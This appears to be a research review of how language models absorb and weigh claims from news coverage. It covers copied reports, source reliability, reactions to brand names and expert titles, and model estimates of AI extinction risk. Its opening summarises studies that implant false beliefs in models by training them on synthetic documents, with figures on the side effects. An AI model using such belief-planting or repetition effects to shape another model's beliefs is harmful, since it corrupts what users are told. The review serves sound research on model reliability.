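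Training models directly on false documents after post-training also made them more likely to treat unrelated fiction as real. One version of Qwen3-14B trained this way gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% before any such training. Some of the belief measured in the earlier experiments could therefore reflect models becoming generally worse at telling fact from fiction. This is less of a concern for *Believe It or Not*, because Slocum and colleagues marked their documents with a tag that Nutter and colleagues found largely removes the problem.

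All of these documents were synthetic, so grafting does not show when a model picks up a claim from ordinary news. Evidence that recall tracks frequency from early in pretraining suggests that models pick up much of this material during pretraining. If so, exaggerated coverage would already have affected a chatbot's model before its developers began post-training.

### How ordinary coverage differs from planted falsehoods

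A planted falsehood takes up a far larger share of its training data than a news story does. Half the documents in *Believe It or Not* concerned a single false claim. If the 40 texts about data centres averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about one token in 375 million of FineWeb. It took 2,000 or more documents to implant a belief, and few studies receive that many reports, though a claim that recurs in coverage of many studies or products could. Even that threshold may not carry over to pretraining, where a model encounters the reports among billions of unrelated pages and forgets part of what it learned between them.

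The planted documents were also uniform, while real coverage is mixed. Applying the rates that Sumner and colleagues found for causal claims in health news (81% after an exaggerated release, 18% otherwise) to the 38 press texts gives a rough idea of the difference. With an exaggerated release, about 31 of the 40 texts would say "causes", and the ideal prediction in a neutral context would give "causes" a probability of 78%. With an accurate release, about seven texts would say it, and the probability would be 18%. The wording of one press release could therefore determine which answer the model rates as more likely. This calculation assumes that the release accounts for the whole difference between the two rates.

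Corrections probably help in proportion to their number. In the original example, a correction from one outlet would lower the prediction for "causes" only from 95% to 93%. In *Layer of Truth*, nine accurate texts for every false one kept false answers below 10%. This result and the failure of the warnings suggest that many accurate stories would do more good than a caveat attached to each inaccurate one. However, the two experiments used different models and methods, and neither included a published correction.

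News stories also attribute their claims, as in "researchers say". *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on attribution, though it concerns beliefs about the self, such as being incapable. Presenting the training sentences as another person's thoughts kept at least three-quarters of the effect in the three models tested. Mixing in sentences that expressed a second belief weakened the effect. Because the study did not test factual claims, this is only weak evidence that attribution protects a model less than disagreement does.

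Exaggerated coverage is also partly true. The study of data centres did find worse sleep, and later research might show that noise from the buildings is the cause. A model that had learned "causes" from the news would then be right, though for a bad reason. The experiments on planted claims can't test this case, because each claim was false from the start. No known study has run a direct test, which would be to train one copy of a model on the original corpus and another on the same corpus with the exaggerated stories corrected, then compare their answers.

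## Do models mistake copies of one source for independent confirmation?

The press release and 37 news stories in the data centre example all rest on one study. That study is their evidence root, meaning the original research, measurement or first-hand report that a text's support for a claim comes from. Treating the 38 texts as separate evidence would be double counting. In pretraining, a model is trained on every copy that remains in the corpus. But a chatbot that retrieves five of the stories has them together in its prompt and could in principle detect that they share a root.

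### Why agreement is not always confirmation

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. If the larger group consists of a guru and ten followers who believe whatever the guru believes, the followers would agree with the guru whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement gives the layperson no extra reason to accept it. Goldman argued that a second expert who isn't completely independent of the first can still add some support if, given the first expert's opinion, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

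Later philosophers questioned how often people behave like the guru's followers. Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that people who adopt someone else's view have often judged that person's reliability first, and would have rejected an absurd claim. Zach Barnett proposed in 2019 that the value of agreement depends on whether it was predictable. If an observer could have been certain in advance that two people would agree, their shared opinion counts for no more than one person's opinion.

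Both replies apply to newsrooms. An outlet that automatically publishes every agency story resembles a follower of the guru, while one that consults an outside expert and drops weak stories adds some support by publishing. People can also add support without new data. If five statisticians separately analyse the same measurements and get the same result, an arithmetic mistake becomes less likely, although all five would miss a fault in the measurements.

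### How much a second report should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let H be a claim, and R₁ and R₂ two reports that support it. O stands for the odds that the claim is true. Then

O(H|R₁,R₂) = O(H) × P(R₁|H)/P(R₁|¬H) × P(R₂|R₁,H)/P(R₂|R₁,¬H)

The first fraction is the likelihood ratio of the first report, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The second fraction is the same ratio for the second report, given that the first exists. If the second reporter gathered information separately, the first report does not affect this fraction, and the two likelihood ratios multiply. If the second report is an automatic copy, it was certain to appear once the first had, whether or not the claim was true. The second fraction is then 1 divided by 1, so the second report does not change the odds.

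Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. Five independent reports multiply the original odds by 3⁵, or 243, which gives 27 to 1.

| Agreeing reports | Probability if all are independent | Probability if the rest copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
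| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |

A reader who mistakes five copies of one source for independent reports will therefore be 96% sure of claims that are true only a quarter of the time.

Many real reports fall between these extremes. An outlet that checks agency stories might reprint 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Its reprint would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and would raise the probability that a story is true from 25% to 33%. Copies can also be good evidence for a different claim. Ten reprints of a press release leave little doubt that the university issued it, but they don't make its account of the study any more accurate.

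*Split the Labor* (2026) expresses the rule in logarithms, so that each independent source adds a term instead of multiplying the odds, and discounts sources that depend on one another. When an informed source doesn't assert a claim, the paper counts that as evidence against the claim. A web search rarely supplies this evidence, because it finds the outlets that ran a story and not those that looked into it and decided against publishing.

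### What kinds of news are copied

In the copying study described earlier, Metales and colleagues drew their articles from 6,877 outlets. Their software broke the start of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least about 60% of their combined sequences. The software linked 18.9% of the articles, which formed 12,243 groups of copies. Most groups were pairs, but 165 spanned 11 to 50 outlets.

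The researchers then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other syndicated material | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Article republished from another outlet | 1 |
| Software error, such as matching login pages | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed with each other on every pair about whether one text depended on the other or on a common source.

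The software would miss two stories that each reword the same press release, so releases may shape the news more often than their low number suggests. The sample also covered news of every kind, and science reporters may depend on releases more than political or sports reporters do.

### Whether models count the copies

Metales and colleagues also tested four models as judges, which decide whether a claim is true before another model learns from it. The claims were about invented people, so the judges could not know the answers, and without a report they accepted almost none. The researchers then showed them one report of a claim, three identical copies from different invented outlets, or three reports in different words. In another condition, they added a note below the three copies saying that these were reprints of one agency story. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each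 judge accepted when it had to answer true or false.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models clearly treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. When it could answer "unsure", though, the rate rose from 11% to 59%, so it too seems to have given the copies some weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different weakness, in that it almost always accepted a single unverified report.

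Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Differently worded reports might be independent, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but reporters working from the same press release also word their stories differently, and readers may not be able to tell from the text that the stories share a source. When a note stated that the three texts were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell to 36%, while Flash and phi4 still accepted nearly all the claims.

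Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow the Bayesian rule. Three copies with a note provide only as much evidence as one report, so the model should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. It accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable. When it had the option to answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with a note, which is easier to defend than rejecting them.

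The small models also responded to more than the number of reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims when three copies came from three outlets, but none when all three came from the same outlet. Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Metales and colleagues showed that prompt length doesn't explain this drop for phi4, but they did not find the cause.

### When repetition outweighs the source

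In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition could overturn a preference for one source over another. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and asked which value was right. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally favoured the agency. The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice.

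All 13 models switched to the social media user's answer. The repetition raised the probability of that answer by an average of 30 percentage points, although it added no new source or information. Attributing the second table to a different user raised it only slightly more, by 34 points. But when a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was just 6 points and the models still favoured the agency. These models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. In the news experiment, by contrast, the number of outlets made a large difference to Llama 3.2's behaviour.

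Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced its effect but usually did not restore their original preference. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect from 33 points to 7 when the choice was between the government agency and social media, and from 46 to 10 when it was between the agency and an unattributed table.

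The experiment made the models choose between two answers immediately, without reasoning step by step. Models have done better on other tasks. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems along with messages that proposed an answer, sometimes a wrong one. The models largely ignored an identical second message. A different message proposing the same answer did influence them, but less than the first had. Perhaps repetition matters less when a model can form its own estimate, as it can in arithmetic but not for the headquarters of an invented company.

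### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model can't discount copies reliably, software can remove them first. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulation where a small model learned from reports that a judge had approved. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. The researchers showed the judge either all the reports or only the earliest from each group of copies. Showing only the earliest reduced the share of copied falsehoods that the judge accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. It also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by at most 4.2 points.

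Counting groups of copies without a judge was much less effective. The software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance that it would recognise all ten copies of a falsehood was 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one copy passed as a second source, and a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources let the falsehood through. The rule also rejected half the true claims, because only one outlet had reported them.

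When a language model had reworded a story, text comparison never linked it to the original. Metales and colleagues added another test, because a rewrite usually keeps the original's names, dates and numbers, whereas a reporter working independently finds new ones. If fewer than 40% of these details in the later story were new, the software treated it as a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

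The researchers then ran both tests on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims.

| Claims the judge accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with verbatim copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, with reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, with reworded copies and invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
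| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row is too favourable because the same software had originally found those groups of copies. The result for reworded copies doesn't have this problem. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted by ten points, presumably because repetition had led it to accept those claims too. The filter didn't help when two outlets agreed on a false claim without copying each other.

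The filter would probably help least with press-release journalism. People had identified 63 pairs of stories as coming from the same source, and the test for new details caught only 11 of them, or 17%. A reporter who rewrites a release often adds a name, a figure or some background, so the story looks independent even if its central claim comes from the release. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for other clues, such as agency credits, ownership, publication times and shared errors. A system with the original release could also compare each story with it.

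### When the model knows how the reports are related

In most of these experiments, a judge that counted copies as separate evidence might not have known they were copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, ruled out this explanation by telling the models exactly how the reports depended on one another. In each problem, two sources each made three reports on whether a hidden value was 0 or 1, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the three reports were independent, and at 1 they were equivalent to copies. The prompt gave all the numbers needed to calculate the one correct probability for each problem.

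The table shows how many independent reports would carry the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source. The last column is estimated from the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave full copies almost three times the weight they deserved. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did not make this error, so language models can avoid double counting. All but three of their 5,952 answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, often gave the reports too little weight.

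Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source only once can make its answers worse. When the three reports were independent, the instruction made Opus and Sol discard good evidence, and their root mean square error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. A developer who adds such an instruction to a chatbot would need to know how the chatbot already behaves and how closely related its sources are.

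These problems stated the correlation between reports, which news stories never do. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers replaced some of the numbers with a verbal description of how strongly the reports depended on one another. Opus then matched the original probability in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. Part of this drop was inevitable, because the models no longer had enough information to calculate the exact answer.

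Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used short invented scenarios instead of probability problems. Messengers passed on records about a disputed fact, such as the location of an object, and the text stated which record each message came from. Repeating a message shifted Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 2 percentage points, and having a second messenger pass on the same record shifted them by 6. Giving the second messenger a separate record shifted them by a further 59 points. That further shift was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol.

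So some models respond to the number of original sources if the text identifies them. But a model can take account of shared origins in one situation and disregard them in another. In a second set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' past accuracy, independence had an effect of 70 points on GPT-5.4 but less than one point on GPT-6 Sol.

### Two papers from the same trial

Medical research provides a more realistic test, because one clinical trial often leads to several papers. The later papers may describe side effects, longer follow-up or a particular group of patients. They add information, but they aren't a second trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models treat them as one.

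One case concerned the migraine drug erenumab. In one task, the models were given a report of a trial called STRIVE and two further papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial called ARISE. They had to identify which of the two further papers came from an independent trial. In another task, which did not mention the first, they were given the STRIVE report with one of those two papers and had to assess the combined evidence, including marking whether the added paper provided independent corroboration.

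GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three such cases. Yet when it assessed the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each case. It recognised an exact repeat or an unchanged set of evidence in all 45 attempts. Qwen3-4B showed the same contrast in the two cases where its answers were usable. GPT-5.5 could evidently link the papers but did not do so when weighing them. Zyskind found something similar with overstatements, which models often rejected once they had to check them separately.

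Instructing GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial eliminated the error in two further cases, where it had occurred in four out of five attempts, and the model still gave credit to independent trials. The instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which still counted the second paper as independent every time. The study supports few conclusions about how often the error would occur across medicine, because only five cases tested this point alone and repeated attempts at the same case measure only how consistent a model is.

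News stories should be harder to link than these papers. The models had the papers' titles and trial registration numbers, whereas a news story may refer to its source only as "a new study" or "researchers in Sweden". Models that make this error even with registration numbers will probably make it without them too. No known study has tested this with retrieved news about the risks of a technology.

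### Agreement among models and among people

Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents read a shared feed and reached conclusions about rumours. They accepted more than half of the rumours, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The agents could give different explanations that all depended on the same unverified connection. A user who asks three chatbots the same question has a similar problem, since the chatbots may cite the same press release or have learned from the same coverage.

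People make comparable mistakes. In experiments published in 2019, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann showed that people tend to treat related pieces of information as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. That year, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil described an "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish agreement among several sources from repetition of a single one. Psychological research cited by Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a statement even once makes people rate it as more accurate.

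The resemblance doesn't show that models and people make this mistake for the same reason. A person may have read the first story last week and forgotten its source, but a model has every retrieved story in its context. The two errors could still compound. A chatbot might state a claim too confidently because it found five versions of one press release, and its user might then trust the answer more because it links to all five.

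## Do models give more weight to reliable sources?

After setting aside copies of a report, a chatbot still has to decide how much to trust the one that remains. Source discernment means changing one's estimate more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for it in nearly 670,000 trials and found almost none. Yet other experiments show models reacting strongly to a newspaper's name or the word "expert". These results are compatible because a model can react strongly to a source without adjusting its estimate by the right amount for that source's reliability.

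### How Learn2Discern works

The test, called Learn2Discern, has 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some are ordinary trivia, and others are about obscure statistics, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. The sources are 132 real news sites, each with a reliability score that combines several existing ratings. The researchers chose equal numbers of sites from each combination of reliability (high or low) and popularity (high, medium or low), which let them separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity.

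In each trial, the researchers asked a model a question and recorded its answer. They then told it that one of the sites had given a particular answer, asked "What do you think now?" and recorded its second answer. The answer attributed to the site was the correct answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

Suppose the true answer is 40 and a model first answers 30. When it hears that a reliable newspaper gives 80, it changes its answer to 50, a move of 20. When it hears the same figure from an unreliable site, it moves by only 5. This model shows source discernment, although the newspaper was wrong. Over many trials, the measure is

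ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, S)

P₁ and P₂ are the first and second answers, S is the site's reliability score, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if larger moves always go with more reliable sites and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured truth discernment, the correlation between how far a model moved from its first answer and how much closer the claim was to the truth than that answer.

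### What the 13 models did

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 in every model. The table shows five of the models. Its third column is calculated from pairs of trials with the same question and claim, and counts a tie as half.

| Model | Source discernment | Moved further for the more reliable site | Truth discernment | Kept a correct first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
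| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 51% | −0.01 | 54% |

Overall, the size of a move correlated more strongly with the site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations were weak. Squaring them shows that popularity accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in rank and reliability for about 0.1%. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

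Even a model that gave more weight to reliable sources could not have scored close to 1. How far an answer can move depends on the question as well as the source, since an estimate of a national economy can change by billions and a count of a spider's legs can't. A model that already knows the answer also has good reason to ignore every source, and the first answer was right in more than a third of trials. The paired comparisons avoid the problem of scale, but their results were still barely better than chance.

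Newer and larger models were better at judging claims but not consistently better at weighing sources. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on sources than their smaller versions, but GPT-5 did not. One possible reason is that a model can often reject a false claim by reasoning from what it knows, but judging a news site requires knowledge of that site. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and no known study has repeated the test on its successors.

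Better reasoning will help least with the findings of a new study, because the model has little knowledge to check them against. Models in the test made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their own first answers were most accurate.

A model might also have ignored the sources because it had only the user's word for what the sources had said. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by presenting the claim as something the model had found in a web search, but source discernment did not change significantly. Users do seem to want source discernment. In a survey of 144 American chatbot users, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

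### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

A model can weigh sources badly because it misjudges their reliability or because it doesn't act on its judgment. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the source's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional scores, so the models were moderately good at identifying reliable sites. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they only partly used those ratings.

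Part of that 0.46 may have little to do with the source. The models rated each site after seeing the claim, so a model could have given the site a low rating because the claim seemed absurd, and then barely changed its belief for the same reason.

With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089, about three times the usual level but still very low. The rating may not explain the whole increase, because the prompt also included instructions to change answers "significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones. Another prompt with similar instructions but no rating also improved source discernment, though it made models abandon correct answers more often.

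In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between judging a source and acting on that judgment. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of publications ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site. Each document had a web address, and they prompted the tested model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows the failure rates for documents in the style of fan fiction.

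| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the fan fiction has the answer | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Answer correctly when *Britannica* contradicts the fan fiction | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Write a summary from both without using the fan fiction | 30% | 7% | 49% |

When an encyclopedia and a piece of fan fiction disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia, so it could tell them apart. But when the fan fiction was the only relevant document, o3 repeated its figure almost every time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, generally did better than others. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones from the same series.

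In another test, the researchers inserted conflicting details into pairs of real news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases. When asked to explain one of these answers, about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other, even though it had not given the Reuters answer.

These results help explain why Learn2Discern found so little discernment. Its models were given one source at a time, so they never had to choose between two documents that contradicted each other. Press-release coverage often contains no such contradiction either. If every retrieved story follows the same release, the model is in much the same position as one given only the fan fiction.

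### Strong reactions to names and titles

Models show much clearer preferences when they have to compare sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 mostly small models pairs of articles with the same content but different sources, and asked which was better. The models with strong preferences largely preferred the same sources. Their preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about health, but 19% of the time if it was about computer vision.

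A figure such as 96% measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. If two articles are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for one journal can decide every choice. Khan and colleagues therefore also used real articles, which differ in content. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among three articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

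Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found an even larger effect in models that read images. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The average result was equivalent to a 99.8% chance of "yes" for the *New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets was close to a professional rating service's (a correlation of 0.88), although the model placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* and the service did the reverse.

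The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as whether the article cited proper evidence. The question was about the news source, so it was reasonable for the name to count most. The model's answers evidently reflected the reputations of famous outlets, but this doesn't show that those reputations would affect its answers about whether a particular claim is true.

Job titles can influence models as much as brands do. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), Bajaj and Tiganj asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how other people or models had supposedly answered. Without this information, the models got 10–12% of questions wrong on a reading test. The error rate rose to 16% when nine other language models had supposedly given the wrong answer, and to 37% when nine experts had. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

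The supposed experts were right only half the time, but the models had no information about their accuracy. Real experts are usually right more often, so giving them extra weight is sensible. To find out whether a model gives a source too much or too little weight, researchers have to include the source's accuracy in what the model reads.

### When the reaction is the wrong size

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions that had four options. They told a model that a predictor had chosen a certain answer and was right with probability r, and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. If the chosen answer is correct, the chance that the predictor picks it is r. If it is wrong, the chance is (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore

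r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

A prediction with a stated accuracy of 25%, which is pure guessing, should not change the model's odds for the predicted answer. A stated accuracy of 95% should multiply those odds by 57, and one of 5% should multiply them by 0.16, moving the model away from that answer. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore make the odds 361 times as high. They became only 4.3 times as high in a small Qwen model and 1.5 times as high in a small Gemma model.

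Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when they were told that the predictor was never right. They also moved slightly towards an answer from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", and much further towards one from the user's dog. They could move away from an answer when a professor ruled it out, so they were not simply choosing any option mentioned in the prompt.

The models in this experiment reacted too weakly to large differences in reliability and too strongly to useless sources. Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for following hints during training could cause this. They tested this on a very small model that received hints from an informative source and an uninformative one. After they rewarded it equally for following either, it followed the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. This shows that such training can produce the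 pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

Pretraining may also contribute. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models learn from documents without consistent information about their origin, so they have to distinguish sources mainly by style. Such a model can learn that people speak respectfully of experts and the *New York Times* without learning how often either is right about a given kind of claim, which it needs to know to be calibrated.

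The tests of stated accuracy used models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. In the double-counting problems described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used a stated accuracy of 65% almost perfectly. The largest models may therefore have little trouble with reliability when it is given as a number, but news stories and press releases don't include one.

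### Reputable sources with an interest in the claim

A university may be a highly reliable source on how many people took part in its study but a much less reliable one on how important the results are. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) uses research on how people learn from others to draw the underlying distinction between judging a source's competence and judging its motives, which a single reliability score combines.

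Suppose a company that makes home batteries issues a press release about its new design. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much weight three statements in the release should be given.

| Statement | Chance of appearing if true | Chance of appearing if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested 200 batteries" | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| "The new battery is safer" | 90% | 45% | 2 |
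| "The new battery can catch fire" | 20% | 1% | 20 |

The company has little reason to invent a fire risk, so its admission is strong evidence. It would often call the battery safer whether or not that was true, so its reassurance is weak evidence. A model that trusted all the company's statements equally would misjudge at least two of the three.

However, an AI company that describes its system as dangerously powerful is also advertising the system's power. Its warning may therefore be weaker evidence of danger than a battery maker's warning about its own batteries.

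People make some allowance for such interests. Research cited in *Under the Influence* (2026) found that people consider a scientific study less credible after learning that private money paid for it. But *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites evidence that disclosing an interest can make people trust a biased expert more, perhaps because the disclosure seems honest.

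Some evidence suggests that models adjust their trust in a source depending on the claim, such as the preference for a medical journal on medical subjects. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested six models with a story about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated explanations of other local events, such as a summer fever blamed on either goat pens or spirits. The table shows how many more points, out of 100, two of the models gave a claim when the better forecaster supported it.

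| Claim | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| New river forecast | 19 | 29 |
| Natural cause of another event | 20 | 30 |
| Spiritual cause of another event | 4 | 6 |

Both models gave the forecasting record less weight when the claim was about spirits, but they gave it as much weight for the causes of a fever as for the river. Skill at predicting water levels is presumably weaker evidence that a source is right about disease. Similarly, a model might trust a university press office's account of what results mean because the university is accurate about what its researchers measured. In the British sample described earlier, a third of university press releases on correlational research exaggerated a causal claim, though most people would consider those universities trustworthy.

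A newspaper's name can also hide a company's interest in a claim. When a reporter rewrites the company's press release, the story appears under the newspaper's name, and a model that relies on source names will treat the claim as the newspaper's. The effect may be slightly stronger if a widely read site carries the story. A model can only allow for the company's interest if it identifies where the claim came from. Schuster and colleagues showed that even a model that favors the more reliable source can lose that preference when the less reliable source's text appears twice.

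### How to test the press-release label

No known study has labelled the same claim as a press release, a news story and a research paper to compare how much a model believes it under each label. Khan and colleagues' method of changing the label while keeping the text would be a good starting point. The claims could come from invented studies of technology risk, so that no model would already know the answer. Researchers would ask a model how likely each claim was to be true, show it the text with one of the three labels or none, and ask again in several wordings.

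The experiment should also vary who issued the text and what it claimed. The source could be a battery's manufacturer, a competitor or a laboratory with no stake in the result. Each could call the battery safe, call it dangerous, or report only a neutral detail, such as the number of batteries tested. A model that considered motives would give more weight to a manufacturer's admission of danger than to its reassurance, while a model that considered only reputation would weight them equally.

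Press releases have a recognisable style, so the researchers would need to put each label on texts in each style. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a model was responding to the label or to phrases such as "is proud to announce". They should also show the model some texts alone and others beside a conflicting account, since the fan fiction experiment suggests models may behave very differently in the two cases.

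To tell whether a model was right to treat labels differently, the researchers would need to know how often each kind of claim is accurate in each kind of document. The hand-coded health releases provide rough figures for claims about cause, but the researchers would first need to make a similar comparison for technology. They could then calculate how much each label should change what a model believes and compare that with how much it did.

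## What do models say about technology risk, and does news coverage explain it?

Most of the evidence on what models say about technology risk concerns AI itself. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. The models could not search the web for an answer. Each gave a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the true figure, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

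| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Part of the models' agreement comes from the method. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. The consistency Kauk reports between runs suggests that single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The 241 models are also not independent, because many are versions of one another and most probably learned from overlapping text.

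More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for the rest. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, but maximum reasoning raised the top of its 90% range by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning.

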